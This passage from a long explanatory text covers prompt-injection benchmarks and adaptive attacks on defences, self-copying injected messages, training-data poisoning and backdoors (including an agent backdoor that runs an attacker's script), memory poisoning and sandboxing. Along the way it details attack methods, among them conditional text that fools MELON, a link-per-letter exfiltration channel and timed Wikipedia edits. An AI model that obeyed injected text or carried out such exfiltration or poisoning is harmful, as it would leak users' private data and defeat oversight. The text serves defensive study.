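The figures for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with a single attempt. Its failures were concentrated in tasks where it operated a computer through the screen, and the rate for those tasks was 4.1% within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.0% in tasks where it called tools directly, as the email assistant does.

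The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic's models ran without their special protections against injection, while other companies' models may have had some. A filter against misuse also passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this barely changed the result. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but with stricter safeguards.

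Scores on this benchmark also go out of date. In July, when it contained 1,130 attacks, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Gray Swan had added attacks from a later contest, and these rates had risen to 4.8% and 27.0%. The most likely explanation is that the attackers had improved.

### Why the number of attempts matters

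The formula for the chance that at least one of *n* people runs an alien program, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that at least one of *n* independent attacks succeeds. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%, but sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing.

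Real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overstates the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The gap arises because a model is weaker in some situations than in others. Suppose attacks never succeed in one task and succeed 10% of the time in another. The average success rate is 5%, from which the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But 100 attempts will almost always produce a success in the second task and never in the first, so the true chance, averaged over the two tasks, is about 50%. An attacker who can find out which tasks the model is weak in will concentrate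 on those.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In one type of task Anthropic tested, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Anthropic's September card includes a harder test for programming agents. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that uses its failures to improve its attacks, had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of the attempts worked, and at least one worked in 31 of the scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect the text a tool returns before the model acts on it. The success rate fell to 2.05%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

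This result is much worse than the 1.0% in the table, for the same model in the same month. The table covers ready-made attacks with at most 15 attempts, while Shade had trained on these scenarios and was allowed 200. Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually cannot practice on the system they will face and risk being caught each time they try.

In the programming tests, Shade broke Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 scenarios in July and 27 in September, while it broke Claude Sonnet 5 in seven both times. The increase may have occurred because the September tests let filters against misuse pass some requests to Opus 4.8, which Shade had broken in 23 scenarios in July. If so, a safeguard against misuse made the agent easier to hijack, although this did not happen on Gray Swan's benchmark.

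### The browser result of zero

In July 2026, Anthropic tested models as web browser agents in 129 environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once against Opus 5 in 11 environments and against the older Opus 4.8 in 81. Anthropic then tested its strongest protection, called auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in only one environment.

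In the invoice example, a probe would check the invoice's text after step 2, and the classifier would check the request to send the customer list in step 5. If each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were independent, one in a hundred would get past both. Anthropic designed them to fail independently, since one checks incoming text and the other checks the agent's actions. An attacker who knows about both can still look for a harmful action that seems routine.

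The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two are compatible, because if attacks succeeded in 2.3% of environments like these, a test of 129 environments would still find no successful attacks about one time in twenty (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). According to the September card, red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, created the browser attacks by testing the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on later models. The red-teamers had not spent weeks looking for a way past auto mode.

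Still, the progress is large. Anthropic earlier tested Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and measured an attack success rate of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved safeguards.

### Defences against an attacker who knows them

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this reveals little, because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks.

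Their automated attacks repeat a loop in which a program proposes texts, tries them on the protected model, scores how close each came to succeeding and uses the best to propose more. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In the reinforcement-learning version, training also adjusts the weights of the language model that writes the attacks, so that it produces more texts like those that scored well. A third version uses the protected model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change, but the researchers found it less reliable. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

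| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the text and tells the model which to heed | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
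| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%. The attackers' knowledge and persistence accounted for almost all of the difference. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario.

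These figures measure success after many tries with feedback, while the 0.1% for Fable 5.1 is for a single attempt. A rate of 96% means that the attacker eventually found a text that worked in nearly every test case. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing it would take. They also tested each defence on its own benchmark, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is the best defence on the list.

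### Why detectors miss attacks

A detector is meant to protect an agent from malicious text, as Carrigan wanted decontamination to protect a telescope from malicious signals. It is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. It scores each new text, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold.

Setting the threshold is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless emails. In a million emails, it would flag 99 of the 100 injections and about 10,000 harmless emails. Fewer than one in 100 flagged emails would be an attack, and a company that blocked every flagged email would lose 1% of its ordinary mail. Raising the threshold would let through more ordinary mail, but also more attacks.

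The larger difficulty is that an attack need not look like one. One text that got past the Protect AI detector claimed that company policy required anyone who moved a calendar appointment to delete a certain temporary file. Some company might have such a rule, so whether the text is an attack depends on who wrote it and what authority they have, which a detector cannot determine from the words. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem, for the same reason. They still consider detectors useful for stopping careless or unskilled attackers.

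MELON tries to detect attacks from the agent's tool calls, without judging the wording of the outside text. It runs the agent normally and records its tool calls, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a neutral one to summarise the material. If the second run produces the same tool call, the call must have come from the outside text, because the summary didn't require it. In the invoice example, MELON would detect the attack if the agent still tried to send the customer list when asked only for a summary.

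The attackers responded with a conditional text. It gave a harmful instruction but told any system making a summary to ignore it. The agent then followed the instruction in the first run, while doing its normal work, but ignored it in the second, which was the test. Whether the text was executable therefore depended on what the agent was doing when it read it.

Another defence, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text it is about to read. If the model repeats the word, the defence treats the text as safe. Nasr and colleagues wrote texts that did not interfere with this check but redefined the model's real task. A model that should have judged whether messages were positive or negative instead sorted them into spam and normal mail, with over 80% accuracy.

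### Training models to rank instructions

Developers have also tried to change how models treat outside text. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and both rank above anything in a tool's results. Training presents the model with conflicts between the levels and rewards it for following the higher one. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra now resists users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions 99.99% of the time.

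Ranking instructions by source only helps if the model correctly identifies where each instruction came from. The successful attacks on StruQ mostly imitated the style of a developer's instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking largely by style.

The model also has to recognize that two instructions conflict. The invoice presents the theft as a step toward answering the manager's question, rather than telling the model to ignore the manager. Nasr and colleagues found this to be a common trick. Prompt Sandwiching fails against it because repeating the manager's question only makes the supposed step seem more urgent. To refuse, the model has to judge whether the manager would want the customer list sent.

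A stricter rule, to ignore every instruction in retrieved text, would stop the assistant from doing some of its job. For example, the manager might ask it to deal with an email in which a colleague requests last month's sales report, and dealing with the email means following that request. The assistant needs to know that the manager has delegated some authority to the colleague, and how much.

### Training against a moving attacker

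In adversarial training, developers attack a model and train it on the results. Nasr and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of attacks is not enough, because the model learns to resist that collection and little else. Research on image recognition had shown this years earlier. Image models gained meaningful protection when developers kept generating new attacks against them during training, but only against the kinds of attack used.

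OpenAI now does something similar with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, Astra failed to handle 0.21% of queries safely, down from 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which consists of other people's attacks, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three. The training clearly carries over to unfamiliar attacks, though perhaps not fully.

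Nobody has refuted Nasr and colleagues' argument, and companies have started to act on it. Anthropic cites the paper in both of its cards when warning that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. OpenAI has also changed its reporting. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reported only one prompt injection score, 0.963 on known attacks, down from 0.998 for the previous model. By September, OpenAI had retired that kind of test because recent models scored too well on it, and had added Gray Swan's results.

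The published tests of the newest models are still less demanding than the 2025 study's tests of its 12 defences. Gray Swan's benchmark is a fixed list, though new entries are added. In the programming tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the latest. Current agents are much harder to hijack with existing attacks. It is less certain how long they could resist an expert who studied one of them for a month, and the scenarios in which Shade succeeded suggest that this varies a great deal from task to task.

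### Messages that copy themselves

Injected text can also include an instruction to forward it. If the email assistant sent the attacker's invoice to everyone in the manager's address book, the recipients' assistants might forward it too.

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a message of this kind in 2024 and called it Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They tested it in a laboratory on email assistants that store old messages and retrieve relevant ones when drafting a reply. The text made the model include a copy of it in the reply, along with private information or unwanted advertising. The recipient's assistant stored the reply and could repeat the cycle when it later retrieved that message. Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed that a similar text could spread among agents that pass their work to one another.

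Whether such a message spreads depends on the average number of new agents that each compromised agent compromises:

*R* = *m* × *q* × *p*

Here *m* is the number of people who receive a copy, *q* is the share of them who use a vulnerable kind of assistant, and *p* is the chance that the text works on such an assistant and copies itself intact. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out, as Turchin's chain of infected civilisations would. Suppose each assistant writes to 50 people, a fifth of whom use a vulnerable assistant. At a success rate of 1%, *R* is 0.1, and an outbreak that starts with one assistant infects about 1.1 assistants on average, counting the first. At 30%, *R* is 3, and the fifth round would infect about 243 more assistants if there were enough left to infect.

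Low success rates therefore give more protection against spreading than against a single determined attacker, who needs only one success. But the averages in system cards may be the wrong value for *p*. Many people use the same few models, so a text that works on one assistant will often work on the next. Someone planning an outbreak would also test many texts in private and release only the best. A new version of the model could suddenly stop the outbreak by making that text fail everywhere.

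When agents share a workspace, one message can reach all of them without an address book. OpenAI tested this with a simulated message board. It gave an agent an ordinary browsing task and filled the board with posts encouraging the agent to reveal private information, promise favours or approve improper access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, and the models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed none of them. The posts did not copy themselves, but an agent that follows such instructions about half the time would probably also repost them if asked.

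## How outside data changes a model in training

Unlike a prompt injection, a poisoned training document changes the model's weights, so its effect remains even after the author takes the page down and the developer deletes the copy. That effect may take months to appear.

Here, the training software reads the outside documents. Developers want each document to make the model slightly better at predicting text in general. If a few hundred documents also determine what the model does in a situation their author chose, those documents are executable relative to the training software, even though it never runs them as programs.

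### How a backdoor forms

For each token in a training document, the software computes a loss,

*L* = −log *P*(next token | tokens before it)

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. It then changes the weights *θ* by a small step that reduces the loss:

new *θ* = *θ* − *η*∇*L*

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradient over many documents.

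Suppose an attacker publishes pages in which gibberish always follows an odd phrase. Each training step on one of these pages makes gibberish slightly more likely after that phrase. Ordinary documents rarely contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the link. The finished model writes normally until the phrase, called the trigger, enters its context window. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The attacker can later activate it by putting the trigger on a web page that an agent will read. The page needs no instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions may miss it.

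General quality tests are unlikely to reveal the problem either, because they do not contain the trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text damages a model's overall predictions and found that the damage grows roughly as a power of the share of text that is corrupted. If that share is a few parts in a million, the damage would probably be too small to notice.

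### Getting into the training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a large dataset, one using expired web domains and the other using carefully timed edits. For years before that, researchers had studied the effects of poisoned data without showing how an outsider could insert it.

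Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because sharing the images would be expensive or legally risky. People who train on such a list download the images later. If a domain on the list has expired, a stranger can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images, for about $60.

The researchers bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They tested the effect by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. In 60% of cases, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture as the object they wanted.

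The timed edits exploited Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order. An attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article:

*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*′ − *t*′₀)

Here *t*₀ is the start of the current snapshot, *t*′₀ is the start of the previous one, and *t*′ is when the software copied the article in that previous snapshot. Most estimates were right to within about half an hour. A bad edit made just before the software copied the article would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without accounting for bans or limits on rapid editing, that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. They made no edits and knew of no real attack on a dataset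 of this size.

Several publishers have since added hashes, which show whether a file has changed. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested delaying each snapshot and applying later corrections to it. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

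The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

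Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly in a newly trained model. A backdoor that puts security flaws into code, by contrast, usually shows up reliably only after further training.

The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse writing. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

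The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The table shows how many documents an attacker would need under three assumptions.

| Training text | A constant 0.1% share | A constant 0.0035% share | A constant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
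| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 5,400 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 8.9 million | 310,000 | 250 |

More training data doesn't protect large models if attackers need a constant number of documents rather than a constant share of the data. It also adds websites through which the 250 documents could enter. However, the last row of the table goes far beyond the experiments. Anthropic also points out that attackers' main difficulty is getting a page into the dataset at all, since anyone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

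Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the switch happen more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. According to the curve they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples.

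The experiments tested only simple behaviours and did not show that a backdoor from early training survives the full later training that turns a model into an assistant. It is also unknown whether the constant number holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for this later training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model again.

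One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
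| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more dangerous trigger because an employee of the targeted company could set off the backdoor just by asking for ordinary work in a company folder. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on general tests. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean models 58.3%.

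These experiments show that poisoned web text can lead an agent to take a harmful action, but they do not extend the constant-number result. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same 0.1% share of poison, so the comparison shows only the effect of model size. That share was roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, in a single training run. They did not test the file-path trigger at that level. A dependable harmful backdoor may therefore need many more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish.

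Larger models can retain less of a poison's effect than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison inserted through public discussion pages to make models favour one named entity over another. After being trained to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Ordinary later training may have corrected this poison more easily because it created a general preference rather than one that depended on a rare trigger.

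### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the attacks above, an inspector could in principle find the trigger and the unwanted response in the poisoned documents. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, could pass to a student in the same way.

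The effect appeared only when the teacher and student were made from the same base model. This may be because two copies of a model associate the same number patterns with the same unrelated ideas. Training on patterns that reflect the teacher's preference would then shift the student's weights toward that preference, but would not have this effect on a model made from a different base.

The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Some of the most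 reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

If the effect is real, inspecting the data offers limited protection, because an inspector could read every item and find nothing wrong. A dataset made only of numbers is almost as restrictive as the black-and-white pictures that a cautious laboratory might accept from an alien sender. Restricting the format this way protects a printer but not a model in training, because training responds to patterns across thousands of examples, and any format that leaves room for choice can carry such patterns.

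Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got a similar attack to work without a shared base model. They had Google's Gemma-3 give short answers to everyday requests while secretly favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, then trained other models on the rest. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 80% of tests that asked for a favourite.

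Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. A judge model that knew both the method and the target removed at most 5.8% of the examples. Another defence had a different model rewrite every answer. They describe the reductions from even their strongest defences as marginal, but the effect of rewriting varied between models. Rewriting cut mentions of Reagan from 80% to 60% in GPT-4.1, and from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

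This attack requires much more access than publishing 250 web pages. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The danger therefore comes mainly from the source of a whole fine-tuning dataset, which could be another AI model whose answers a developer uses for training.

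### Text that an agent stores

Agent memory is a middle case between injection and training. The weights stay the same, but text from one session can affect another. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for such attacks, describes what the agent retrieves before session *t* as

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory left by earlier sessions, *x*ₜ is the user's new request and *ρ* is the retrieval method. Suppose a bookkeeping agent reads a hostile web page in session 3 and saves a false note that the user has approved a supplier's new bank account. In session 20, the user asks the agent to pay that supplier. The software retrieves the note, which now looks like the agent's own record of the user's wishes, although the page may no longer exist. Deleting the note would end the attack, but someone has to find it first.

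Storage gives a single page many chances to work. Suppose the page has a 50% chance of getting its note into memory, and each later session has a 20% chance of retrieving the note and then a 30% chance of acting on it. If the sessions are independent, the chance of harm within 50 sessions is

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.3)⁵⁰] ≈ 48%

compared with 3% for one later session.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that outside text can make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about a user. The models may use these facts even after the original text is gone. Defensive instructions in the prompt worked inconsistently across models and against adaptive attacks. Probes of the models' internal activity did better, but only someone with access to that activity can use them. Given one injected example and one clean one, the best probes ranked the injected one as more suspicious 93% to 99% of the time.

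According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), defences against ordinary injection only partly cover memory poisoning. The paper adds that saving and retrieving more text helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more openings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, relied on the agent storing the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that discarded duplicates would defeat it.

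### Removing the poison

Filtering works well against conspicuous poison. The filters that failed against Phantom Transfer caught every poisoned example in a standard dataset with an odd trigger word. But if a small, constant number of documents is enough to create a backdoor, a filter must catch a larger share of the poison as the attacker plants more. If 100 documents are too few, as in the gibberish experiments, a filter that lets no more than 100 through must catch 90% of the poison when the attacker plants 1,000 documents and 99% when the attacker plants 10,000. In Hu and colleagues' tests, poison written as ordinary technical prose was also far more effective than imitation transcripts of an agent at work. With the file-path trigger, the success rate for the largest model was 92.7% with the prose and 3.2% with the transcripts.

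Deduplication would probably do little against these attacks on training data, because removing exact copies would leave nearly all of the poisoned documents in place. Souly and colleagues gave each document a different opening and different gibberish, and Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style.

Later training has had mixed success in removing backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what the backdoor does may have no such examples.

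In Hu and colleagues' strongest case, training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on safety preferences and 92.7% after practice on command-line tasks. The backdoor had barely worked before this training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent gives commands, and the clean data taught the model that format.

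Earlier studies summarised by Souly and colleagues also disagree about whether later training removes backdoors. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors producing gibberish survived later training, while those that bypassed safety rules mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, also in 2024, fine-tuned backdoors into a version of Claude. These survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning. Later training may be best at removing a backdoor when its examples cover the same behaviour, but that does not explain every result.

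Finding a backdoor by searching for its trigger is hard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers three tokens long, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Like the alien sender in Leech's calculation, the searcher may learn nothing from a near miss. Souly and colleagues found that a newly poisoned Pythia model sometimes responded to phrases similar to the trigger, but these responses soon became rare as training continued on clean data. The backdoor faded much more slowly, so for a time the clean training made it harder to find.

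Auditors can instead look for the unwanted behaviour. When Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, a judge model flagged a problem in 100% of tests of a model that always favoured Reagan, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on a model that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished either poisoned model from the clean one.

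A backdoored agent still has to issue a command before it can do harm on the user's computer. Since nobody can guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run and limiting the agent's permissions.

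## Limiting what the reader can do

Restricting an agent's permissions is a form of sandboxing. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a reader can do, whatever instructions a message contains. Decontamination and quarantine are meant to keep a bad message from reaching the reader, while a sandbox is meant to limit the harm if one gets through and takes control.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 engineering report, separates the risk from an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance, but the possible damage has grown because people now give agents much more access. A limit on damage holds no matter how often an attack succeeds. If an assistant can spend at most $20 a month, an attacker who hijacks it every day still gets no more than that.

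### Least privilege, confinement and the confused deputy

Computer scientists worked out the main ideas in the 1970s, when programs belonging to different people often shared one large computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles. One is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the permissions the job requires, to limit the damage from accidents and attacks. Another is to deny access by default and list the exceptions. If an administrator forgets an exception, someone who can't do their job will soon report it, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

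In the invoice example, the email assistant had three tools but needed only the one that reads mail to list the bills due this week. If the software had switched off the other two for that request, the invoice would have lost its roughly 30 bits of control over which file left the company and who received it. This is difficult to do for a general assistant because its job, and therefore the permissions it needs, change with every request.

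In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone else. A company might want to run another firm's payroll program on its own salary records. Even if the company blocks files and network connections, the program might use a covert channel, a mechanism not intended for sending information. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give a computer's load and power consumption as examples. The payroll program could compute hard for one second to send a 1 and rest for one second to send a 0, while an accomplice's program on the same machine measures how slowly its own work runs. At that rate, sending a 16-digit card number, which is about 53 bits, would take less than a minute.

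Agents have covert channels too. Willison describes one that Ayush Paul found in Claude's web-fetching tool and that became public in July 2026. To stop the model from putting private data into a web address and then visiting it, Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that came from the user, a search, or a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and told the agent to find the user's profile by following the links that spelled the user's name. Each click passes one letter, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, to whoever runs the site, so an eight-letter name takes eight clicks. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it fetches.

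The confused deputy, which the NCSC compared with prompt injection, is also an old problem. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler could write to any file in a system folder, because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for debugging output, and when one user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had permission to change that file even though the user didn't, and nothing checked whose authority the compiler was using.

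One remedy is to make users supply a permission along with the file's name. Saltzer and Schroeder describe such a permission, called a capability, as an unforgeable ticket for a particular object. The compiler would use its own ticket for the statistics and the user's ticket for the debugging output. The user has no ticket for the billing file, so the trick would fail.

Like the compiler, the email assistant has access that the attacker lacks, in this case to the customer list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Tickets would help if the manager's question about bills came with a ticket to read mail but not one to open the customer list. But if the model chooses the tickets after reading the invoice, the attacker can influence its choice.

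### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once. To steal private data by prompt injection, an attacker needs the untrusted content to get instructions to the model and the outside connection to send the data out, so removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

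Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The words "change state" make the rule broader than Willison's. An injection can make an agent delete the manager's files even if the agent has no way to send data out, so someone who checked only for the trifecta could miss that risk.

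Removing each property from the email assistant stops a different part of the attack and costs the manager a different service.

| Change to the assistant | Harm it stops | Task it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads mail only from approved senders | The attacker's invoice never reaches the model | Handling bills from new suppliers |
| Has no access to private mail or files | The model has no customer list to send | Answering questions from company records |
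| Cannot send, delete or load anything outside | The customer list stays in the company | Replying to mail and tidying the inbox |

Each of these changes has limits. An attacker may take over an approved sender's account, or an approved sender may forward a stranger's text. Removing private data hardly makes sense for an email assistant, because the mailbox is private. Meta's example of an agent without private data is a bot in a test environment.

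Willison thinks outward communication is usually the easiest to remove, but its routes are easy to overlook. EchoLeak used an image in an answer. In May 2026, researchers reported a similar route in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email users at their own addresses without approval. The emails could contain external images, and opening such an email could send private information to an attacker's server.

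A company can also narrow a capability without removing it. Meta suggests that the assistant might send mail freely to trusted recipients and ask a person before writing to anyone else. If there are 50 trusted recipients, none of them an outside attacker, the choice of address falls from about 20 bits to 5.6. The attacker could still have the assistant email a colleague asking them to approve a payment.

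An agent's permissions can also change partway through a job. Meta would let an agent search the web without access to private data, then remove its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. If the agent opened the files first, their contents would already be in its context window when it read a hostile page, and it could still contact the outside world.

### Fixing the plan before reading

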